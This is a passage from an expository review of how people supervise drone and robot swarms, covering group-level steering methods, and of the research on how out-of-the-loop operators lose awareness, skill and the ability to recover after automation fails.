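The measure of success is also a problem. The screen shows the number of goals, but Hexmoor reports only utilities, which depend partly on goals and partly on winning and losing the ball, so a reader cannot tell whether the team with the higher utility won. Each team's utility also depends on the other's play, since taking the ball from an opponent helps one team and hurts the other. In the second case, Italy's utility was 36.9, the same as without reorganisation, and the gap widened only because Brazil's utility fell.

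Hexmoor makes no claims for the quality of his soccer simulation, but says that the results "are generic and transfer to other domains". Three cases are too few to support that, since each team has six possible combinations of norm and switch, which makes 36 possible pairings of the two teams' settings. The game also has only 22 players, while the article's title refers to massive multi-agent systems. Matching agents to suitable roles would probably help drones too, but how much depends on how different the drones are. A hundred identical drones would gain little from changing places unless some had developed faults.

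An experiment on the main claim would need people as supervisors. Each of them could run the same simulated search under four arrangements:

1. a good fixed setting, with no intervention allowed;
2. orders to individual drones;
3. changes to shared norms and traits;
4. both kinds of control.

The researchers would repeat this with 10, 50 and 200 drones, varying the order between people to allow for practice. They would record the ground searched, the drones lost, and how long each supervisor took to notice a problem. To measure workload, they could ask supervisors to rate it and give them a small side task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, since people respond more slowly when they are busy.

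The problems should include some that affect the whole group, such as a storm, and some that affect one drone, such as a fogged camera. If Hexmoor is right, supervisors who give individual orders will do worse as the number of drones grows, while those who change shared settings will do about as well with 200 drones as with 10. Individual orders would probably still be better with 10 drones, or when only one had a fault. If changing the settings worked no better than keeping them fixed, the supervisor would have added nothing, because the designer could have chosen the fixed setting before launch.

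No later title on Southern Illinois University's list suggests such an experiment. McLaughlan and Hexmoor published papers on command structures in 2011 and on self-configuring systems in 2012. Hexmoor later worked mostly on other subjects, including building evacuation, vehicle platoons and blockchain.

### Do the traits need to be cultural?

In the program, a cultural trait is a number that changes how agents weigh their options. Renaming the caution setting c "uncertainty avoidance" would not change its effect on the drones. The question is whether the name, or the research behind it, helps anyone design or supervise the group.

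Naming the controls after cultural traits could help a supervisor learn to use them. Most people have some idea of how an individualistic team differs from a close-knit one, and can guess what moving the slider will do. A trait can also combine several technical settings. Greater uncertainty avoidance might make every drone keep more battery in reserve, stay closer to its neighbours and check a sighting twice before reporting it. The supervisor would then move one slider instead of three, and the settings would change together in a sensible way.

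But Hofstede's research does not determine which technical settings belong together. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2008) explains that it is not feasible to derive the details of behaviour from high-level cultural dimensions alone. Its example is that nobody could work out from the five dimensions whether a woman in a Muslim culture should initiate a handshake with a man. Similarly, a value for uncertainty avoidance does not specify how much battery a drone should keep in reserve. The designer has to write that rule, which determines how the drones behave.

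The names can also mislead. Uncertainty is different from risk, and a person who dislikes uncertainty may prefer a known danger to an unknown one. Suppose drone 17 has a 4 per cent chance of being lost over the ridge and an unknown chance, between 1 and 5 per cent, of being lost in the valley. An agent that avoids risk would probably choose the valley, while one that avoids uncertainty might choose the ridge. *Man On The Loop (MOTL) ISR Supervision* lists one of the two traits as "risk aversion". If the program treats it that way, a supervisor who takes the name "uncertainty avoidance" literally could expect the agent to choose the ridge when it would probably choose the valley.

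Hexmoor proposed adding power distance, Hofstede's dimension for how far people accept unequal power. Agents with more power would supervise the others and deal with the human supervisor on their behalf. With ten leaders for 100 drones, the human supervisor would deal with only ten agents. This would change the group's structure as well as its settings, but a designer could appoint ten leaders without any reference to culture. The human supervisor would also have to direct individual agents again, and the limits on how many she can direct would apply to the leaders.

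An experiment could separate the effect of a setting's name from that of the setting itself. Three groups of people would control identical drones using sliders that differed only in their label, which would be "individualism" for one group, "weight on own results" for another and "A" for the third. The researchers would compare how quickly each group learned to use the slider, then give everyone a new scenario with a different best value. If the cultural label helped only in the first scenario, it would be useful for training but could give supervisors false confidence afterwards. If the plain description worked as well as the cultural label in both scenarios, the designer could drop the cultural label.

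## Other ways to steer a group as a whole

Norms and cultural traits change how agents weigh their options. A supervisor can also steer a group by changing its tactic, a few of its members, its surroundings or the limits on what it may do. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, divide the methods into four types:

- intermittent: the operator selects some of the robots and gives them a new behaviour;
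- persistent: the operator continuously steers the swarm or a few of its members;
- environmental: the operator changes something in the surroundings, and nearby robots react to it;
- parameter setting: the operator changes a number in the robots' rules, which Kolling and colleagues consider arguably the most indirect influence.

### Tactics and parameters

If each drone carries several programs, the supervisor can switch the whole group from one to another with a single message. Kolling and colleagues gave their simulated robots seven programs, including one for gathering and one for spreading out. To spread out, each robot finds the part of the area that is nearer to it than to any other robot, moves towards the centre of that part, and repeats.

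Suppose two drones have to watch a ten-kilometre road and start at kilometres 0 and 4. The halfway point between them is kilometre 2, so one drone moves to kilometre 1, the middle of the first two kilometres, and the other moves to kilometre 6, the middle of the last eight. Repeating this step takes them to 1.75 and 6.75. They end up at 2.5 and 7.5, where each watches half the road.

The supervisor picks the tactic, but not which drone takes which half of the road. She can only use tactics the designers included, and some work only in certain places. The spreading program, for example, is guaranteed to reach a good arrangement on open ground, but not among obstacles.

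Changing a parameter alters how the group carries out its tactic. *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm that moves like a liquid and has two main parameters. Viscosity determines how strongly each robot matches its neighbours' velocity, and density how closely the robots pack together. A camera tracks the operator's hand. An open hand makes the swarm soft enough to flow around obstacles, while a closed hand makes it hard enough to push things. The robots fill the area under the hand's outline, but the operator does not choose which robot goes where.

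Eguchi and colleagues first tested fixed settings without an operator. Sixteen simulated robots had 60 seconds to get past obstacles or to push an object into a goal. For comparison, the researchers used RVO, a common collision-avoidance method, with the same parameters for both tasks.

| Controller | Got past the obstacles | Delivered the object |
|---|---|---|
| Soft fluid | 49 of 50 trials | 18 of 50 |
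| Hard fluid | 35 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| RVO | 8 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Neither fluid setting was best at both tasks, so an operator could benefit from being able to change the setting. In a second experiment, 17 people controlled the swarm in virtual reality. The hardest task was to push an object out of the way and then bring every robot through the gap. All 17 people succeeded with the adjustable fluid and eight succeeded with RVO, and they rated their workload about half as high with the fluid. On the two simpler tasks, success and workload did not differ significantly between the two methods.

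This experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the parameters. In the RVO condition, each robot followed one joint of the operator's hand instead of helping to fill the hand's outline, so the layout may explain part of the difference.

### Leaders, predators and stakeholders

The supervisor can also steer a few agents and let the others react to them. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) simulated this with leaders, which attract the other agents, and predators, which repel them. Leaders and predators respond only to the operator. Goodrich and colleagues also tried "stakeholders", which respond partly to the operator and partly to their neighbours.

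Suppose 100 drones are flying north and can all see one another. The supervisor turns one leader east. At each step, every other drone adopts the average heading of the group, which closes 1 per cent of the gap between its heading and the leader's. The followers need 69 steps to turn halfway. With ten leaders, they close 10 per cent of the gap at each step and need only seven steps. The supervisor can therefore use fewer leaders if she steers them for longer, provided the leaders stay within sight of the others.

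In the simulations by Goodrich and colleagues, leaders were more effective than predators when ordinary agents responded to each in a special way, but this changed the structure of the group. Without that special response, the group kept its structure, but the operator needed more than one leader and risked splitting the group. Stakeholders kept their influence over certain types of group better than leaders did, perhaps because they respond to their neighbours and so are less likely to leave them behind.

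A predator is useful when the members of the group cannot receive instructions, like birds near a runway. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, had 24 people use a simulated sheepdog to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen. In one condition, participants steered the dog with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons to make it circle left, circle right, drive the flock or stop, and the computer worked out its path from the outline of the flock. Participants penned an average of 20 animals in 90 seconds with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the buttons, at an average of 9.66 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.87 for the joystick.

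Participants could not command individual animals in either condition, so the experiment does not compare direct with indirect supervision. It does suggest that people steer a group better when a program handles the geometry, as the "drive" button did by keeping the dog behind the flock at a safe distance from its edge. Even so, 10 participants preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two kinds of control. Loosely bound flocks were harder to pen and sometimes broke up, and one participant asked for several dogs to gather the separated groups.

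A person can also influence a group by giving it information. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), each participant steered one robot in an otherwise autonomous swarm. Once that robot knew where the target was, the participant could broadcast the location to other robots within range and then send their own robot to the target.

Some interfaces steer the swarm as a single body, without leaders. *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026) describes an interface that the operator controls by moving their upper body. This kind of steering occupies the operator continuously, so it is more like piloting one aircraft than supervising many.

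### Beacons and marked hazards

An operator can also change the agents' environment instead of commanding them directly. In the simulation by Kolling and colleagues, the operator uses beacons, which are virtual signals with a location, a range and an instruction. Every robot within range follows the instruction of the nearest beacon, and a beacon stays in place until the operator removes it.

A supervisor could place a beacon at the mouth of a valley to make drones climb, including any that arrive an hour later. She doesn't need to know where the drones are, because the beacon can broadcast to the whole area. However, she cannot choose which drones come within range, and if none fly that way, the beacon has no effect.

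Operators can also mark places for robots to avoid. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) describes a study in which 31 people tapped squares on a tablet to keep simulated robots out of hazards. Robots that entered a hazard stopped working. Participants could free trapped robots by swiping near them, but a command that applies to a place affects every robot there, so the swipe also pushed working robots within a certain radius.

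Operators have more work to do when more places need beacons. Kolling and colleagues estimate that making robots stop at each of 75 targets would take about 225 actions, because the operator has to place, reset and remove a beacon at each target. Selecting robots instead could take even more actions, and their number would grow with the size of the swarm.

### Switching between stable patterns

Some groups settle into a pattern by themselves and return to it after a small disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. Mathematicians call such a pattern an attractor. In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich (2014) propose that an operator manage a swarm's attractors instead of its members.

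Their simulated swarm has 100 agents that fly at a constant speed. Each agent moves away from very close neighbours, matches the heading of those within a certain distance (the orientation radius), and is drawn towards any it can see. The swarm settles into either a flock, in which all the agents fly the same way, or a torus, a ring of agents circling a roughly fixed centre. The torus is suitable for watching a place, and the flock for moving to the next one.

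Two numbers between 0 and 1 distinguish the patterns. Polarization measures how well the agents' headings agree, and angular momentum measures how consistently they circle in one direction. A flock has polarization close to 1 and angular momentum close to 0, while a ring has polarization close to 0 and angular momentum close to 1. An operator can therefore recognise the pattern without following any single agent.

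Changing the orientation radius is not a reliable way to choose the pattern. At a radius of 8, agents with random starting positions formed a flock about as often as a ring. Agents already in a flock stayed in it as Brown and colleagues lowered the radius, and began to circle in both directions only when it reached zero. The effect of a given radius therefore depends on what the group was doing before. Engineers call this hysteresis.

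Brown and colleagues switched the pattern with stakeholders instead. They changed a flock into a ring by drawing the stakeholders towards a nearby point, and a ring into a flock by turning the stakeholders' headings towards a distant one. After 200 seconds they stopped steering and checked whether the new pattern lasted.

More control did not always help. When many stakeholders obeyed the operator completely, they circled the point in a tight flock instead of spreading into a ring, and they resumed flying as a flock when the steering stopped. The operator can choose between a flock and a ring, but where each agent flies depends on how the agents react to one another.

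In larger swarms, the operator needed many more stakeholders. Brown and colleagues therefore added a quorum rule, under which an ordinary agent follows stakeholders when it senses more than a set number of them nearby. With the threshold at zero, the number of stakeholders needed to switch the pattern stayed roughly constant as the swarm grew from 100 to 400 agents. But because a few stakeholders can switch the pattern, a few faulty or hostile agents can too. Raising the threshold gives some protection but makes the swarm less responsive to the operator.

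These tests used a program as an idealised operator. They show that the patterns can be switched in simulation, but not that a person could reliably switch them with real robots.

### Binding policies

A supervisor may care less about how the agents do their work than about what they must never do. Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues looked to human and animal societies for ways to keep order among software agents and robots, and proposed binding policies to set such rules. An authorization policy permits or forbids an action in certain circumstances. An obligation policy requires an action when something happens, or waives that requirement.

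For the drones, "do not fly below 100 metres over the town" is an authorization policy, and "report when your battery falls below 20 per cent" is an obligation. Norms and traits work through an agent's own reasoning, whereas separate software can check a proposed action against a policy and block it. A policy can therefore constrain an agent that has a faulty program or comes from another manufacturer. The supervisor can also change policies while the system is running, without rewriting the agents.

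The software can enforce only what it can detect. It can check whether a drone is flying at 100 metres, but not whether it is alarming the residents. Policies can also conflict, for example if one requires a drone with a low battery to land at once and another forbids it to descend over the town. Somebody has to decide in advance which policy takes priority.

A ban does not make the group useful, since 100 drones could obey the altitude rule by staying on the ground. Rules about single actions also do not prevent unwelcome group behaviour. For example, 50 drones could hover at 101 metres above the same house without breaking the rule. The supervisor could add a policy against more than five drones over one square kilometre, but then each drone, or the software that checks it, would have to know where the others are.

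### Controlling density by chance

Density control sets how many agents are in each region without assigning individual agents to regions. Every agent moves between regions at random, with probabilities the supervisor sets. Engineers have proposed this method for swarms of small spacecraft.

Take 1,000 agents and two regions. At each step, an agent in region 1 moves to region 2 with probability 0.05, and an agent in region 2 moves to region 1 with probability 0.20. The numbers settle when equally many agents are expected to cross in each direction:

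0.05 × n₁ = 0.20 × n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of agents in regions 1 and 2. Region 1 must therefore hold four times as many agents as region 2, so the regions hold 800 and 200 agents, or 80 and 20 per cent. About 40 agents still cross in each direction at every step.

If all the agents start in region 2, the expected share in region 1 after k steps is

x(k) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.75^k)

The number 0.75 is 1 − 0.05 − 0.20, so each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap. After ten steps the share is 0.755, so about 755 of the 1,000 agents should be in region 1.

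The supervisor can set the split and the speed separately, because the ratio of the two probabilities determines the split and their sum determines the speed. If she divides both probabilities by ten, the group still settles at 80 and 20 per cent, and only about four agents cross in each direction at each step. That saves fuel, but only about 179 agents would be in region 1 after ten steps. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the expected split would reach 80 and 20 per cent after one step, but 160 agents would keep crossing in each direction at every step.

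The settled number in region 1 varies by chance. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation, is

√(N × 0.8 × 0.2)

where N is the number of agents. This is about 13 agents for a group of 1,000 and about 1.3 for a group of 10. As a share of the group, the variation falls from 13 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because agents that happen to stay too long in one region are offset by others that leave early. With 100 times as many agents, the variation is only ten times as large.

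An individual agent's position does not become more predictable as the group grows. In the long run, each agent is in region 1 with probability 0.8, whether the group has ten members or 1,000. If the supervisor needs drone 17 in region 1 at noon, she has to send it there directly.

The method also works when agents fail. If 200 of the 800 agents in region 1 fail, the 800 agents left across both regions will redistribute themselves without new orders, with about 640 in region 1 and 160 in the other. This restores the shares but not the original numbers, so region 1 will still be short of agents.

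Adding agents reduces the variation if they move independently. If a programming error gave all of them the same random numbers, agents in the same region would all leave or all stay, and adding more would not help. A strong wind that blew many drones across the boundary at once would cause a similar problem.

### Selecting robots or placing beacons

Kolling and colleagues tested how well 32 people, mostly students, could steer a swarm. Targets appeared at random places on a map, about one every four seconds, each with 1 to 50 units of information. Robots had to get close to collect it, and a target lost half a unit per second while no robot was near enough. After 25 minutes of training, each person carried out seven five-minute missions, on open ground or among obstacles.

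Each participant used only one method of control. Some placed beacons, and others drew a rectangle around a group of robots and gave the group an instruction. Those robots stayed selected as they moved. With 100 robots, people who selected robots scored 779 on average, and people who placed beacons scored 627.

Beacons' lower precision may explain much of this. An instruction to selected robots changed the behaviour of about 10, while one given through a beacon changed about 30. In the beacon condition, scores tended to be lower the more robots each instruction affected. A badly placed beacon also keeps affecting robots until someone removes it.

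Selection is more direct than using beacons because the operator picks out particular robots, but the operator still commands them as a group, much like a squad of ten drones. The result is therefore evidence for commanding smaller, more precisely chosen groups, not for steering 100 robots one by one.

Kolling and colleagues also varied the number of robots on two of the maps with obstacles. They made each robot weaker in larger swarms so that total capability stayed similar. The table gives the share of all available information that each method collected on those maps. It includes two swarms without an operator. One wandered at random, and the other used a program to find targets and call in nearby robots.

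| Robots | Selection | Beacons | Random wandering | Target-seeking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 39% | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 36% | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| 150 | 28% | 26% | 32% | 49% |
| 200 | 31% | 27% | 32% | 51% |

Beacons worked slightly better than selection with 50 robots, but selection worked better with 100 or more. People did worse with larger swarms using either method, while the target-seeking program did about equally well at every size. The number of robots still mattered when people commanded groups, because they had less precise control over each robot in a larger swarm.

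In open ground, robots wandering at random collected 64 per cent of the information, more than when people controlled them with selection (49 per cent) or beacons (38 per cent). On the three most complicated maps, human control and random wandering did not differ significantly. The target-seeking program beat the average participant on every map.

That comparison favours the target-seeking program, which Kolling and colleagues wrote for this particular task. They deliberately gave people only general-purpose behaviours, because designers of real systems cannot foresee every mission. Practice may also improve people's results. An experienced operator who had worked on the interface collected 72 per cent in open ground by selecting robots, more than random wandering did.

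### When it helps to wait

The fan-out formula assumes that a robot's performance falls while its operator is busy elsewhere. But a swarm's performance can improve during that time, because its members need time to respond to one another. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "neglect benevolence" for cases in which an operator does better by letting the swarm settle before giving another command.

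Suppose the drones are 100 metres apart and the supervisor orders a spacing of 300 metres. Each minute, they remove a tenth of the difference between their current spacing and the ordered one. Immediately after giving the order, she decides she wants 200 metres instead. If she sends the new order at once, the drones take 22 minutes to get within ten metres of that spacing, because they slow down as they approach it. If she waits six minutes, they will already be about 194 metres apart, and the new order will keep them near 200. If she waits 20 minutes, they will be about 276 metres apart and will not get within ten metres of the 200-metre spacing until minute 40.

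It is therefore sometimes best to give a command immediately and sometimes best to wait. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines this effect formally and proves that it exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change depends linearly on the system's state and inputs. The paper also gives an algorithm for calculating the best time to give a command, which a computer could use to advise the operator.

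In Walker and colleagues' experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a field to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was less useful. Participants could stop the swarm, give it a heading, or apply constraints that spaced the robots out but kept them together. Each robot misread the heading it was given by a random amount, then adjusted its heading every two seconds to the average of its own and its neighbours'. Each new heading introduced new errors, which took time to even out.

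Each participant worked under three conditions: no delay, a ten-second delay in each direction, and the same delay with a display that predicted the robots' positions.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well the links between neighbouring robots hold the swarm together. With a delay, participants gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected, which Walker and colleagues take as evidence of neglect benevolence. But participants found fewer targets, so the extra waiting was not enough to improve their search. The delay also changed what they could see, and the experiment did not vary waiting time separately.

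The predictive display offers better support. With it, participants found almost as many targets as they did without a delay and gave about a third fewer commands. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the difference in commands only just missed the usual threshold.

Participants also differed in how often they applied the constraints. Frequent use improved coverage, but it gave the robots less time to agree on a heading, and the swarm strayed further from the one ordered. The number of targets found did not differ between frequent and less frequent use, so how often an operator should apply the constraints may depend on whether coverage or direction matters more.

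People can learn when to act. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people came close to the best timing when changing a swarm's shape. Displays that showed the robots' progress towards agreement more clearly could improve people's performance.

### What the supervisor needs to know

Indirect supervision requires knowing how the setting affects the group's behaviour. In density control, the supervisor can calculate the expected split from two probabilities. In the flock-and-ring model, she would need to know the group's previous pattern as well as the setting. An operator may find it hard to learn a relationship that is clear to the designer, as shown by the participants who did worse than random wandering. One remedy is to simulate each setting and show the supervisor the likely result before she confirms the setting.

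She must also see the state of the group, and an average is not enough for that. If half the drones fly north-west and half north-east, their average heading is north, although no drone is flying north. Polarization would be 0.71 instead of 1, a sign that something is wrong, and a count of separate groups would show that the swarm has split. Neither measure covers drones that have stopped reporting. In Kolling and colleagues' simulation, robots that lost contact with the base disappeared from the operator's screen, so a display should also show how many are missing.

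The group then needs time to respond. With the original probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20, only about 610 of the 1,000 agents would be in region 1 after five steps. If the supervisor changed the probabilities again at that point, she would never see her first setting bring the share to 80 per cent, and might wrongly conclude that it had failed. She should normally let the group settle before judging a setting, unless the setting is clearly doing harm or she can reliably predict where the group is heading. Some problems, such as a drone ten seconds from a power line, leave no time for this and need a direct order or a quick response from the agent's own program.

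## How well people supervise what they no longer handle

A supervisor who steers 100 drones through a shared setting still has to step in when one of them heads for a power line, or when the setting itself stops working. Many psychologists and engineers doubt that she would do this well. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person who stops acting on individual machines loses track of what they are doing.
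2. She also loses the skill to handle them.
3. Because the machines usually work, she comes to trust them too readily.
4. When a machine does need her, she therefore notices too late or does the wrong thing.

Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-loop performance problems and the use of intermediate levels of automation*, count supervisory control as a form of out-of-the-loop performance. By that standard, the objection applies to people on the loop whether they set a group's norms or watch it with the power to veto its actions.

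Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate, such as taking over when something goes wrong. The operator then needs more skill than before but gets less practice. Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies rather than her own experiments, so each step of the argument needs separate evidence.

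### Losing track of the machines

According to Bainbridge, an operator who controls a plant by hand knows its latest readings and also remembers recent predictions and decisions about it. This knowledge takes time to build. Operators who were about to take over manual control sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring has to make the first decisions without that knowledge. If the supervisor suddenly has to fly drone 17 herself, she knows the value of c and the state of the coverage map, but not which way the drone was turning or what it was avoiding.

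Endsley and Kiris tested this step in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, and studied what happened when the program failed. Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) lists the five levels they compared: no automation, suggestions only, action with the person's consent, action unless the person vetoes it, and full automation.

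Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Gawron reports that people gave the most correct responses after manual control and the fewest after full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people had probably lost awareness because they had switched from active to passive information processing. The task involved a single system, so the experiment does not show what happens when a person gives up control of each agent but keeps control of the group.

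Which part of the work a person gives up also matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with 30 people, participants recovered less well after a failure when they no longer carried out the actions themselves. People who supervise drones at the group level likewise don't carry out the actions of individual drones.

### Losing skill

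Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a plant smoothly from one steady output level to another with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner when it is already behaving strangely and they have to take over.

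The evidence from pilots, which Gawron summarises, is mixed. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006) used instructors' ratings of 110 professional pilots in simulated flights and reported that those who used automation had weaker manual flying skills and checked their instruments less effectively. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that they had kept their skills in manual control and instrument scanning, but that their cognitive skills had suffered more. The pilots navigated worse with older radio beacons than with the flight computer, and were worse at recognising failures without automation.

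A drone supervisor should worry more about losing the cognitive skills, because she would seldom steer by hand but would often have to work out what had gone wrong. She may also have no manual skill to lose. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. A supervisor who joins after the drones have become autonomous would have to get that experience in training.

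### Trusting too readily

Complacency means checking a reliable machine less than one should, so a supervisor can miss a drone that has stopped reporting. Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, such as confirming a bad value of c because the computer recommended it.

Long periods without trouble encourage complacency. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can watch closely for only about half an hour. An alarm can replace close watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem either, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. Gawron cites a simulator study of 18 airline pilots who reported unrelated thoughts 21 per cent of the time on uneventful flights and 7 per cent when a flight did not go to plan.

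People can supervise automation better when they still make one of the decisions themselves. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots. Pilots who still decided when to release the weapon responded faster when monitoring than those whose computer did everything.

Bainbridge also noted that even an attentive operator often cannot check each of a plant computer's decisions in real time, because the computer was chosen to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge at a higher level whether the decisions are acceptable, and may have no good standard for that. A supervisor of 100 drones similarly cannot check every leg of every flight, but she does have some standards for the group, such as how much ground it has searched and how many drones it has lost.

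### Performance after a failure

The main statistical evidence for the last step is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues published it in 2014 and summarise it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation ("DOA" in the title). They expected more automation to help while it worked and make things worse when it failed. They named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

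For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and ranked them again by result. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
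| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages fit the prediction, although the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The individual experiments were less consistent. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of them, did not change in four and improved in two. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is among those that support the prediction most strongly, with a τ of −0.84 for both recovery and awareness.

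These numbers are based on ranks and do not measure how much worse people did. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions and treated two as tied unless they differed significantly. An experiment with two conditions and a significant loss therefore scores −1, whether people recovered 5 per cent more slowly or took twice as long.

The loss seemed much larger when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Only two of the six experiments that made this change measured recovery, and their average τ was −0.90. The researchers therefore recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if manual recovery is a serious concern, but two experiments are too few to support a general rule.

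### Tests with professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery, and it found no effect. Two of the others were about drones. In one, people performed worse with more automation even when the automation was working. In the other, an earlier paper by Cummings and Mitchell, the degree of automation made no difference to performance or awareness.

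*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with varying amounts of automation. More automation improved their situation awareness, and the expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

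Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was in one of the plant's valves, not in the computer helping the crews, and that a working computer might well help people deal with a valve failure. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values, and that each condition had only eight crews. The crews' own ratings pointed towards the lumberjack effect. The criticism about the valve is the most serious, because the lumberjack effect concerns people whose automation has failed. But Wickens and colleagues accept that how far the effect applies to real work remains an open question.

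Results from other realistic tasks also differ on whether automation reduces workload. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe and colleagues) found that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant differences in mental workload. Automation does not always leave people with little to do, so the first steps of the objection may hold in some jobs and not in others.

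### Is setting a group's behaviour active work?

Supporters of group-level supervision can reply that the objection applies to people who only watch. A supervisor who studies the losses, raises c, checks the coverage map and lowers c again is making decisions. If passive processing causes people to lose awareness, as Endsley and Kiris concluded, she should remain aware.

This reply is more convincing for the group than for individual drones. The supervisor chooses the group's setting, and each drone then chooses its own flight legs. If people stay aware of what they decide, she should know how cautious the group is and how well it covers the area, but she may know very little about an individual drone, such as drone 17.

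She also needs enough decisions to keep her busy. Suppose she changes c six times in a four-hour shift and spends five minutes on each change. She then works actively for half an hour and watches for three and a half hours. She should not make extra changes just to stay alert, because a swarm can perform worse if its operator does not let it settle. If a program recommends each value of c and she only confirms it, she has even less to do.

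*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024), by the NASA researcher Immanuel Barshi, uses "on the loop" in roughly the veto sense. Barshi explains why the hours of watching are difficult by using the example of a coffee maker with a timer. It is easy to set it and go to bed, but someone who had to supervise it all night in case it failed would not get much sleep.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested the reply. Swarm experiments have mostly measured how well people did the task, how hard they found it, or how well the swarm held together. The closest evidence comes from Lewis and colleagues, whose operators may have lost some awareness when a program planned their robots' routes. But those operators still dealt with individual robots and did not steer the group by adjusting a shared setting.

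A direct test would compare supervisors who set c themselves with others who watch a program set it. Researchers would stop the search at random moments and ask about the group's coverage, its losses and the state of particular drones. They would later make the shared setting fail without warning and time the recovery. If the people who set c knew more about the group and recovered faster, that would support the reply's claim about active work. Their answers about particular drones would show whether they were also more aware of individual members of the group.

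### One faulty drone among 100

Even a supervisor who knows the state of the group can miss a fault in one drone, because it barely changes the group's average. Suppose a working drone searches one hectare a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If drone 60 stops searching, the average for all 100 drones falls from 1 to 0.99. That average varies from minute to minute with a standard deviation of 0.2/√100 = 0.02, so she would not notice the change.

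An alarm for each drone works better. Drone 60's figure is 0, which is five standard deviations below normal. The designer has to decide how far a figure must fall before the alarm sounds. If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a working drone falls three standard deviations below average about once in 740 readings. With 100 drones each sending one reading a minute, there would be a false alarm every seven or eight minutes, and the supervisor would soon learn to ignore it. At four standard deviations, false alarms would come about every five hours. With 1,000 drones, that same threshold would produce one every half hour, so larger groups need a threshold further below average.

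No threshold would detect the fogged camera, because the drone still reports the ground as searched. Someone has to look at the pictures, or the system has to test the cameras, for example by sending each drone over a marker in a known place.

A group can also hide faults by compensating for them. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can camouflage a failure in this way until it can no longer compensate. Suppose 100 drones are searching an area and 85 are enough to finish on time. As drones fail, their neighbours cover the ground, and the coverage map still shows no gaps after 15 failures. The sixteenth failure leaves a gap, and the supervisor may think the trouble has just begun. She needs to see how many spare drones are left as well as how much ground the group has covered.

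Better displays may not be enough. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that people benefited when the automation of individual plant components was more transparent. Their third experiment did not find the same benefit for automation that took over the actions in a procedure. They advise caution about applying the principle to automation that works like an agent, as the drones do.

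### Taking back control

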